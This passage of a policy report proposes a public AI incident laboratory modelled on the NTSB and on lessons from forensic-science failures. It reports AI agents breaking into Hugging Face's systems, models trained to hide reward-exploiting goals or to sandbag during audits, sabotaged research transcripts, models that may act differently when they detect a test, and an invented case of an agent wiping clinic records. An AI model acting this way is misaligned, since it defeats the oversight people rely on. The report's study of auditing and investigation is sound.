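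Australia already has something close to an investigation board. The Cyber Security Act 2024 (Australian Government, 2024) established a Cyber Incident Review Board to examine serious cyber incidents without assigning fault. The board can require organisations to produce documents, and the Act has sections on the board's independence and on how courts may use the information it receives. However, a minister must approve the terms of each review, and the board covers only cyber incidents. These include an AI agent entering a government portal but not one giving a patient dangerous advice.

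The table sets out the position in December 2026 and what each authority's rules meant for the Hugging Face break-in.

| Authority | Who must report | Who can compel evidence | Who must publish | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models | European Commission | Nobody | OpenAI notified the EU |
| California | Developers of the largest models | Attorney General | Emergency office, in a yearly summary from 2027 | Below the threshold, officials said |
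| New York | Large developers, from January 2027 | Attorney General | State office, in a yearly report | Law not yet in force |
| White House task force | All AI companies, with no stated penalty | Nobody | Nobody | Demand came three months later |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Nobody (voluntary) | Nobody | Nobody | Guidance came three months later |
| FTC | Nobody | The FTC, through the courts if necessary | The FTC, if it brings a case | Subpoenas sought documents on safety incidents |
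| Australia | Nobody yet | Cyber Incident Review Board, for cyber incidents | The board | No known Australian link |

Police and prosecutors could also seize evidence if they suspected a crime. But hacking laws generally require intent, a requirement that is hard to apply when an AI agent acted against its operator's wishes, and a company under criminal investigation has a strong reason to stop sharing information.

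### How the National Transportation Safety Board works

People who want an AI investigation body usually point to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and selected road, rail, pipeline and marine accidents. It began in 1967 with administrative ties to the Department of Transportation. Congress cut those ties in 1974 because the board often had to examine the department's own decisions. For example, the department's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, so it may have approved the part that failed.

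The board has five members, who serve five-year terms. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. The board can enter premises, inspect records and equipment, and issue subpoenas, but it cannot make rules or impose fines.

After an airliner crashes, an investigator in charge divides the work among groups for areas such as the engines, structure and recorders. The board then invites organisations that can help to become *parties* to the investigation. The FAA always takes part, and the manufacturer, the airline and the unions usually do. Parties provide engineers who know the aircraft and work in the groups under the board's direction, but they may not send lawyers or insurers. They may propose findings, but only the board writes the conclusions. Its staff publish their factual reports in a public file, and the members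 vote on the probable cause, usually at a public meeting. The board then makes safety recommendations, and the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to respond to any addressed to the department.

Under this procedure, OpenAI's researchers would have joined the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, since nobody else knew the systems as well. Hugging Face would also have been a party. OpenAI could have commented on the draft, as it did on METR's. But it could not have chosen the dates or excluded its own safeguards from the questions, and it would have lost the right to remove confidential information. The NTSB may publish even a trade secret if necessary to protect health and safety, after giving the owner notice and a chance to comment.

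The law also bars anyone from using the board's accident report, including its finding of probable cause, as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. This is meant to keep parties from fighting over the report's wording with a future trial in mind. Courts can still admit the staff's factual reports, so injured people can use the measurements and recordings but have to prove the cause with their own experts. Texas excludes more, making all written reports by its forensic commission inadmissible.

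Under the party system, a manufacturer that may have to pay the victims helps to collect the evidence, while the victims' families can't be parties. In 2000 the research organisation RAND concluded in *Safety in the Skies* that this created an inherent conflict of interest, and urged the board to rely more on outside experts. The board has kept the system because it can't employ specialists on every aircraft. An AI investigator would depend on companies even more, since only the developer knows how it trained its model.

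### When a company breaks the rules

The board can punish a party by removing it from an investigation. In March 2018 a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and killed its driver, Walter Huang. During the investigation, Tesla published statements that blamed him. The board removed Tesla as a party in April, although the company said it had withdrawn voluntarily. Tesla still had to provide evidence. In 2024 the board penalized Boeing after the company told journalists about details of the investigation into a door plug that blew out of a 737 in flight. Boeing stayed a party but lost access to the information the investigators were collecting.

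The board's 2020 report on the Mountain View crash found that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane and that Huang did not react, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied on the system too much. The board also blamed Tesla's weak monitoring of whether drivers were paying attention. In 2017, it had recommended better monitoring to six carmakers. Five replied, but Tesla had not answered more than two years later.

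A separate regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, had the power to require changes to the cars. In December 2023, after the regulator's own investigation and six years after the NTSB's recommendation, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's controls on driver attention. Investigators who are separate from a regulator can criticise it for acting slowly, but they can't force it to act faster.

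The model has worked partly because aviation produces good evidence. Regulators require airliners to carry crash-resistant recorders, and crashes are obvious. AI systems have no such requirement, and their incidents can be harder to notice. For example, OpenAI took a week to learn that the agents inside Hugging Face's systems were its own.

### Bills and proposals

GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations for filling these gaps. Three concern reporting. Mandatory reporting should cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would remove the doubt about OpenAI's research model. Companies that report early and candidly should get some legal protection, called a *safe harbor*, which governments would pilot first. Two more concern evidence. Governments should specify which data developers have to preserve and require more reliable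 ways of tracing an agent to its operator. Sufficiently serious incidents and near misses should also be investigated independently. Finally, developers should have to plan repairs, and somebody should check that they carry them out and that the rest of the industry learns the lessons.

Independent investigation would be the biggest change, because nothing in American or EU law currently requires it. Its effect depends on who decides whether an incident is "sufficiently serious". If companies decide, the result will resemble what happened at Washington's forensic laboratory, where managers told their oversight board only about the complaints they considered important.

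A bipartisan bill from November in the US Congress would create a review board for both cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A joint board would be practical because the worst AI incidents of 2026 were break-ins, and the same evidence is often useful for both kinds of investigation. The risk is that the board would treat an AI incident as a security breach and focus on finding the network's vulnerability, when it would be more useful to investigate why the agent tried to break in.

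Opponents have blocked an earlier proposal for an AI Safety Board. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a July draft by Senator Mark Warner, is more modest. It would set up an AI Risk Board inside NIST, with members chosen by several agencies and outside experts, some of them from AI companies. Members would have to disclose their financial interests publicly and stay out of decisions that would benefit their employers. The board would develop tests and best practices, but investigating incidents is not among its duties. Companies could report incidents to NIST voluntarily. The draft's requirements are much stricter before release than after an accident. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a powerful new model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for every day the model was available.

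The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and to preserve forensic records, including model weights, so investigators can work out what happened, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. The preservation requirement would have mattered at OpenAI, which put its research model into restricted storage voluntarily. These records would be of limited use until some agency has staff who can examine them.

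Support for legislation is growing. Twenty-six members of the House of Representatives started an AI safety caucus in November, citing the Hugging Face breach. Seven of them were Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*), even though the White House has steadily opposed regulating AI.

### What opponents say

The broadest objection is that new rules slow down American companies. President Trump made this argument in a December 2025 executive order, in which he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and complained of a patchwork of 50 different systems. The objection has some force against overlapping deadlines, since a company may soon have to report the same incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. It is much weaker against a single federal investigator, which would not regulate anyone and would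 open cases only after something had gone wrong.

Companies also fear that a candid report will be used against them in court. Hoefer lists what a good report contains: what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. A plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Companies that face this risk will have lawyers write their reports, which will make the reports less useful. Safe harbors and the NTSB's rule on evidence both address this problem, but they may also prevent somebody harmed by an agent from using the best account of what happened. The NTSB's compromise, which protects the conclusions but leaves the facts available, seems fairer than protecting everything.

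A similar dispute over subpoena power arose when Congress considered strengthening a federal board that reviewed cyberattacks. Critics warned that subpoenas would make cooperative companies defensive. The NTSB's experience suggests otherwise, because manufacturers still cooperate with it even though it can subpoena them. They also benefit from taking part, for example by learning early about faults in their own products.

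The hardest objection to answer is that the body might fail to keep its material secret. A body that stored the transcripts and weights of the most capable models would attract foreign spies, and a leak could do more damage than the incident under investigation. Investigators could avoid some of this risk by examining the material on the company's premises, as METR did at OpenAI, but they would then have to trust the company's staff to give them the right files.

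### Bodies that governments failed to create or keep

A well-designed public body may never be created. In 2009 the National Academies asked Congress to create an independent National Institute of Forensic Science, which would set standards, fund research and promote the accreditation of laboratories. The committee insisted that the agency be outside the Justice Department because prosecutors depend on forensic evidence to win cases. Congress never created the institute, nor did it pass Senator Patrick Leahy's 2011 and 2014 bills to set up a forensic science office inside the Justice Department.

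In 2013 the Justice Department and NIST set up a smaller substitute, the National Commission on Forensic Science. Its members included scientists, judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laboratory directors, but it could only advise the Attorney General. In January 2015 the department told the commission that what evidence prosecutors must share before a trial was outside its scope. Jed Rakoff, a federal judge, resigned in protest, and the department reversed its decision within days. The commission later persuaded the department to tell its examiners to stop claiming a "reasonable degree of scientific certainty", a phrase with no scientific meaning. In April 2017 Attorney General Jeff Sessions let the commission's charter expire and moved the work inside the department. He also suspended a planned review of FBI testimony in disciplines other than hair comparison.

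The Cyber Safety Review Board came closest to the kind of body reformers now want for AI. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021 with the NTSB as the model, and it started work in 2022 with members from government and private companies. It had no subpoena power, and no statute established it. Biden's order told it to begin with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies broke into the networks of several federal agencies, but it first reviewed a flaw in widely used software and never examined SolarWinds. Critics also objected that some members worked for competitors of the companies under review.

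The board could still be blunt. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into government email accounts, and blamed the company's security culture. When the Trump administration took office in January 2025, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including this board. The board never finished its investigation of how Chinese hackers had got into American telephone companies.

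A single executive branch official could end either the forensic commission or the cyber board without asking Congress. The NTSB has its own statute and budget, and no president has closed it. That protection is strong but incomplete, since President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before Brown's term ended.

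## How a public AI incident laboratory could be staffed, tested and governed

An AI incident laboratory with the power to compel evidence could still reach wrong answers. The FBI had all the prints it needed in the Mayfield case, and Washington's forensic laboratory was independent of the police when it reported a false match. A government that creates such a laboratory has to decide who will work there, how outsiders will know whether its examiners are right, and who will control its budget and reports.

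### The cases side by side

The table compares the forensic cases and the AI investigations of 2026. "Scope" means the choice of what to examine.

| Case | Examiners' employer | Who set the scope | Who could see the raw evidence | Who found the problem | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayfield fingerprint | FBI | FBI | FBI, Spanish police, the court's expert | Spanish police | Examiners record their analysis before the comparison |
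| FBI hair testimony | FBI | Police and prosecutors | FBI | DNA laboratories, decades later | Review of old cases, limits on wording |
| Massachusetts drug tests | State health department | Police | Laboratory staff | Colleagues | Dismissal of thousands of convictions |
| Colorado DNA tests | State detective agency | Police | Laboratory staff | An intern | Review of over 1,000 cases |
| Houston police laboratory | City police | Police | Laboratory staff | Outside scientists, for a television station | Separate laboratory with blind tests |
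| Washington, D.C. | City agency | Police and prosecutors | Laboratory staff, later prosecutors' experts | Prosecutors' experts | Oversight board gained access to all records |
| Queensland | State health department | Laboratory managers | Laboratory staff | An outside biologist, then a public inquiry | Independent director, advisory council |
| Randox, England | Private company | Police forces | The company | Police investigation | Retesting at other laboratories |
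| OpenAI's agents | OpenAI, METR, Redwood Research | Mostly OpenAI | OpenAI, and the outsiders in part | Hugging Face | New monitoring of agents |
| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, and METR by agreement | Anthropic | Anthropic withdrew its first explanation |
| UK AISI's test | UK AISI | UK AISI | UK AISI, Anthropic, METR | UK AISI's security monitoring | METR agreed to review it |

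Forensic failures occurred under every kind of employer, so changing who employs the examiners is not enough. Managers and accreditors found almost none of the failures. This makes internal checks look worse than they are, because an error that a manager catches early rarely becomes a scandal. But most of the people who found the failures had seen the underlying material, not just the laboratory's report, so someone outside the laboratory's management should always have access to the files.

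### Staff and money

The NTSB gives an idea of what a national investigator costs. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists 421 full-time-equivalent staff in 2025, including 118 in aviation. Pay and benefits came to $98.8 million, or about $235,000 a person, out of a budget of about $145 million. The board takes on more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year and helps with about 450 foreign ones.

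Government bodies that test AI models are smaller. UK AISI has about 200 staff, according to its advertisement for a director, and DSIT, its parent department, reports that more than 100 of them are technical. Most of the institute's job offers are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, plus a pension contribution of 29% of base salary. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the government's 2025 spending plans include £240 million for the institute.

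The US counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the administration renamed it. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISSI describes its teams as small and employs only US citizens, which rules out many AI researchers.

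IFP, an American think tank, estimated that the center needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. The president's budget for 2027 requested $27 million. Rep. Jay Obernolte has sponsored a bill that would provide $20 million, though he told a July hearing that the center needed closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. All these figures cover testing models and setting standards, so investigating incidents would cost extra.

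IFP's cost model can also give a rough price for an incident laboratory. It uses a salary of $195,200 for each technical employee, near the top of the ordinary federal scale, or about $350,000 with other costs included. At that rate, forty examiners and five support staff would cost $15.75 million a year. IFP's allowances for further overheads, contracts and computing bring the total to about $20 million.

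Computing would take only about $1.4 million of that, which is probably too little. The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents used roughly $400,000 worth of the company's models, so three or four like it would use up the year's computing budget. The laboratory could accept free computing from the company under investigation, as METR did, but a public laboratory shouldn't depend on a company's generosity to finish its work. The NTSB has a separate emergency fund, and an AI laboratory could keep one for large incidents.

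A laboratory with 40 examiners would finish about 19 investigations a year if each one took five people three months of full-time work and examiners spent 60% of their time on cases. It would therefore have to choose its cases, and the companies involved should have no say in the choice.

### Hiring from the companies under investigation

The people who best understand how large models are trained mostly work for the companies that train them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the July hearing that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested they join the government for "tours of duty". These would bring in recent knowledge, but an examiner who expects to return to OpenAI in two years has a reason to go easy on the company. A laboratory therefore also needs a permanent core of staff.

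Excluding everyone who has worked for an AI company would also be a mistake. In April 2026, Collin Burns was asked to resign as the center's director after the White House realised he had once worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk. A rule disqualifying people for such work would leave a laboratory with few examiners who have seen a frontier model trained.

Narrower rules would deal with the conflicts of interest. Examiners could sell their shares and options in AI companies before they start, and the laboratory could publish their past employers. They would not work on cases involving an employer from, say, the previous three years, and would wait a year before joining a company they had investigated. The NTSB's lawyers already run a yearly financial disclosure programme for its staff.

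Governments could rely on outside evaluators instead of hiring, but there are very few. METR investigated OpenAI's agents and then agreed to review the incidents at Anthropic and UK AISI. If METR's methods have a weakness, it will affect all three reviews. METR also has to stay on good enough terms with the companies to be invited back. England's forensic regulator found that an organisation nobody can replace is hard to discipline. A public laboratory could use METR and others as second examiners while keeping enough staff of its own to do the first examination and judge the contractors' work.

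### Who controls the laboratory

CAISI's recent history shows how quickly a unit inside a government department can lose its independence. After Burns left, his successor left after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has been acting director since. The center has stopped publishing its research. In June, responding to reports that officials had ordered it to stop, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let the center keep publishing where possible (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

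An incident laboratory needs its own statute and budget, and leaders with fixed terms whom a minister can't dismiss over a finding, because it will sometimes have to criticise the government. Australia's review did this when it found fault with officials' response to OpenAI's agent. Some people think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money, and that may be true for a testing unit.

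The law should also require the laboratory to publish every finished report by a deadline. The laboratory could withhold passages for security, but the report should mark where. An oversight board needs staff who can open any case file, which Houston's board has and Washington's lacked. Examiners need a way to take complaints to that board without going through their managers. The law should set a minimum number of blind tests, because no rule prevented the number in Houston from falling.

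### Tests with planted faults

An AI examiner can be tested with a model or transcript in which the tester has planted a fault, just as a drug examiner can be tested with a sample whose content is known. In exercises that researchers call auditing games, one team plants a fault and another tries to find it.

A team led by Samuel Marks of Anthropic ran a well-known blind test of model auditing in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scored it, then trained it further to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

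Later results were much worse. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that UK AISI ran with two partners. One team produced five models, two of which hid some of their ability during tests, a practice known as sandbagging. The other three were honest but had odd habits that might look suspicious, such as switching languages. With 160 person-hours, a second team of three or four people classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly labelled all three honest models as sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. Taylor and colleagues caution that ten models, two games and one team of investigators are too few to support statistical guarantees.

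The three false accusations matter as much as the miss. If a laboratory blames a model's hidden motive when the cause was faulty software, people will repair the wrong thing. Tests should therefore include plenty of cases with no hidden fault. In the British game, an accusation counted towards a win only if a referee found the evidence for it reasonably clear. That rule is useful because a public laboratory needs examiners who can show other people why they are right.

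Reading records is closer to an incident examiner's daily work. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave 25 auditors the complete records of AI research projects. In 12 of the 22 records, an expert had deliberately skewed the result. The auditors had 90 minutes for each record, could use AI assistants and could rerun the experiments. In random pairs of audits, one of a skewed project and one of an honest project, the auditor of the skewed project was more suspicious 59% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. At one cut-off for suspicion, auditors caught 51% of the skewed projects and wrongly accused 31% of the honest ones. They fully identified what the expert had done in only 17% of their opportunities to do so.

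Ninety minutes is short, and the auditors' experience varied, but the study supports having more than one examiner. On a scale that gives half credit for a partial answer, a single auditor averaged 21.9%, while taking the better answer from two auditors gave 33.9%. Combining all the audits of each record raised the score to 47%. These gains assume somebody can tell which auditor is right. The best AI model tested, Claude Fable 5.1, fully identified 32% of the planted faults without running any experiments, though its lead over the human auditors could be due to chance.

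False alarms become a much bigger problem if the laboratory searches ordinary transcripts for problems. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of projects were skewed, only about 1.6% of the auditors' accusations would be correct. When the laboratory investigates a known incident, something has certainly gone wrong, so an accusation is more likely to be correct, but an examiner can still blame the wrong cause.

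AI investigators can repeat a test many times, which people can't do once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses. The guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of runs when the agent used ordinary chat and 58% when it had the best additional tool. Averaged across tools, success ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. A success rate measured on one kind of planted fault may therefore be badly wrong for another. These models are public, so a laboratory would have to make new ones to test its own staff blind.

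### Scoring the answers

The tester also has to decide what counts as a right answer. Tests of fault-finding in agent transcripts usually compare the examiner's answer with a label for the step where the run went wrong. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites research that found that always naming the last step would be right 67–96% of the time on existing tests. Similarly, a chemist who always answered "cocaine" would score well on a test where most samples were cocaine.

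Canale and Soulis check the examiner's answer by rerunning the agent. They restore the run to just before the step the examiner named, substitute the examiner's correction, and let the agent continue five times. They do the same with the agent's original action and subtract that success rate, so the examiner gets no credit for recoveries that would have happened anyway. On 62 failed runs, corrections from the best of 13 AI models raised the agent's success rate by 51.3 percentage points. A correction can work without addressing the original cause, so a laboratory would still need some tests in which it planted the cause itself.

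### How many tests a claim needs

If a test series produces no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so a lower claimed error rate requires more tests. The investigators in the British game spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 per model. Shenoy and colleagues allowed an hour and a half per record.

| Claimed error rate | Tests needed without a mistake | Hours at 48 per test | Hours at 1.5 per test |
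|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 1,392 | 44 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 2,832 | 89 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 14,352 | 449 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 143,760 | 4,493 |

At 1,800 working hours a year, an examiner would need about eight years of full-time testing on whole models to support a claim of an error rate below 1%. To show a rate below 5%, an examiner would need 59 tests with no errors, or 93 with one error. The laboratory could pool its examiners' results, but the total could hide a few weak examiners, as it did in the Ames study of cartridge cases.

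The tests also have to be different from each other. Each of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench appears in four of its 56 models. If an examiner who recognises a behaviour once will recognise it every time, a perfect score on all 56 models counts as only 14 independent tests, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 19% rather than 5.2%.

For now, a laboratory can learn a lot from far fewer tests, because examiners make so many mistakes. An examiner who is wrong half the time has a 97% chance of failing at least one of five tests. A new laboratory could reasonably begin by mixing about 20 planted cases a year for each examiner into the real ones and publishing the raw counts. Nobody today can report even a result as modest as "found the cause in 14 of 20 planted cases" for any AI investigator.

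### The clinic's case from start to finish

Suppose the laboratory exists and the clinic reports that its AI agent has wiped the booking records. All the figures here are invented.

On the first day, the laboratory orders the clinic, the software company and the model's developer to keep all their records. Staff first copy whatever will disappear soonest, then the database log, the transcript, the system prompt and the list of permissions, and they note the model version. For each file they calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. They replace patients' names with codes. The developer must keep that version of the model available.

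**Withholding the company's theory.** That afternoon the software company writes that the receptionist caused the problem by giving a vague instruction. The case manager files the letter where the examiner can't see it. The examiner receives the database log and the agent's commands and their output, but not the agent's chain of thought.

In the first finding, the examiner writes that at 2:14 a.m. the agent's account deleted 6,200 current bookings, and that nobody else was using the account. The database had sent a long warning, but the transcript contains only its first two lines. The examiner signs and dates the finding. Then, following sequential unmasking, the case manager releases the receptionist's request and the permissions, and later the chain of thought, in which the model wrote "this looks like the backup copy". The examiner records what each item changes and lists the possible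 causes to test. The case manager hands over the company's letter only after this is done.

**Reruns.** The examiner rebuilds the situation just before the deletion and has to check that the copy is faithful. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show why. They restored saved states of a simulated environment five times each, and the five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states they tested. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at one setting and 20 at another, because the saved state left out the position of a random number generator. Five matching reruns can therefore all be wrong in the same way. At the clinic, the examiner repeats the agent's recorded commands and confirms that the rebuilt database gives the same replies as the original log. The examiner then runs the agent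 50 times under each condition:

| Change | Runs in which the agent deleted the current bookings |
|---|---|
| None | 45 of 50 |
| Full database warning restored | 3 of 50 |
| Unrelated text of the same length as the missing warning | 44 of 50 |
| Precise request from the receptionist | 0 of 50 |

The unrelated text shows that the warning's content made the difference, not just the extra length. The company was right that a clearer request would probably have prevented the deletion, but so would the full warning, which the company's own software had cut off. An examiner who had read the letter on the first day and tested only the receptionist's wording would have seen deletions fall from 45 to zero and might have stopped testing.

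For blind verification, a second examiner in another organisation receives the original records without the first examiner's notes or the company's letter. She searches the transcript with a different company's AI model. She agrees about what happened but blames only the missing warning, because she did not test the wording of the request. After the two examiners compare their work, she repeats the first examiner's wording test and accepts the result. The report records that they disagreed at first, and why.

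**The report.** Each finding has its own level of confidence:

| Finding | Confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted the current bookings at 2:14 a.m. | High | The database log and the transcript agree |
| The missing warning and the vague request both contributed | Moderate | Reruns on the same model version, after an initial disagreement |
| The model mistook the records for a backup | Low | Only the model's own written reasoning |

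The report also gives the examiners' results on similar planted cases, so that readers can judge how much weight to give the word "moderate." The software company may comment on a draft, and the laboratory publishes the comments along with any changes it made in response.

**Notice.** Other clinics use the same software, so the laboratory warns them as soon as the reruns are finished, without waiting for the report. It contacts the clinic, the receptionist and the affected patients before it speaks to journalists. US law requires the NTSB, as far as practicable, to do the same for the families of people in accidents. The laboratory keeps a list of everyone who received the report so that it can tell them if it has to withdraw a finding.

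### Where the comparison with forensic science fails

A crime laboratory holds the bag or blood tube it tests, and the suspect can't alter it. An AI laboratory would have to get nearly all its evidence from companies that may be at fault. In the clinic's case, the software company that blamed the receptionist also held the transcript. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that model providers have no standard procedure for disclosing evidence. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, investigates AI agents without needing permission, using the traces they leave on public websites. But two of the five investigations listed in its *Incident Investigations* describe the model and its operator as unknown. A legal power to demand records would solve much of this problem, provided the laboratory knows which records exist.

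Physical evidence can last for decades, but a company may change or retire an AI model within months. The FBI could search Mayfield's fingerprints 19 years after police took them, and laboratories tested the DNA in the hairs from Santae Tribble's case more than 30 years after the murder. Even while a model is available, Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that exact replay may be impossible if it runs on a provider's own servers. Governments could require companies to store the version involved in any serious incident, as OpenAI chose to do with its research model. Whoever stores a model that has already broken into another company would also need to guard it.

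Unlike a fingerprint, a model may behave differently under examination if it detects that the rerun is a simulation. The British institute could not rule this out for the newer models it tested. An AI laboratory therefore has to disguise its reruns from the model, in addition to disguising fake cases from its examiners, as Houston does. If the clinic's agent had left the bookings alone in every unedited rerun, the examiner couldn't have told whether the deletion was a rare accident or the model had detected that the database was a copy. The examiner would at least have to search the model's reasoning for signs that it suspected a simulation and report how often they appeared.

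Methods for examining AI models also go out of date much faster than fingerprint methods. A 2011 study of fingerprint examiners is still relevant because fingerprints haven't changed. Results from testing examiners on this year's models may not apply to next year's, whose faults may be harder to detect or whose written reasoning may be different. Many generations of models would be released during the eight years of testing needed to support a 1% error rate. Accreditation for AI examiners should therefore expire quickly, perhaps after a year or whenever the laboratory starts to examine a substantially new kind of model, and new planted cases should come from recent systems.

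In some ways AI investigators have an easier job than forensic scientists. Five examiners can each work from an identical copy of a transcript, whereas a DNA test uses up part of the sample. An investigator can also run the clinic's agent 200 times, changing one thing at a time, which a detective can't do with a burglary.
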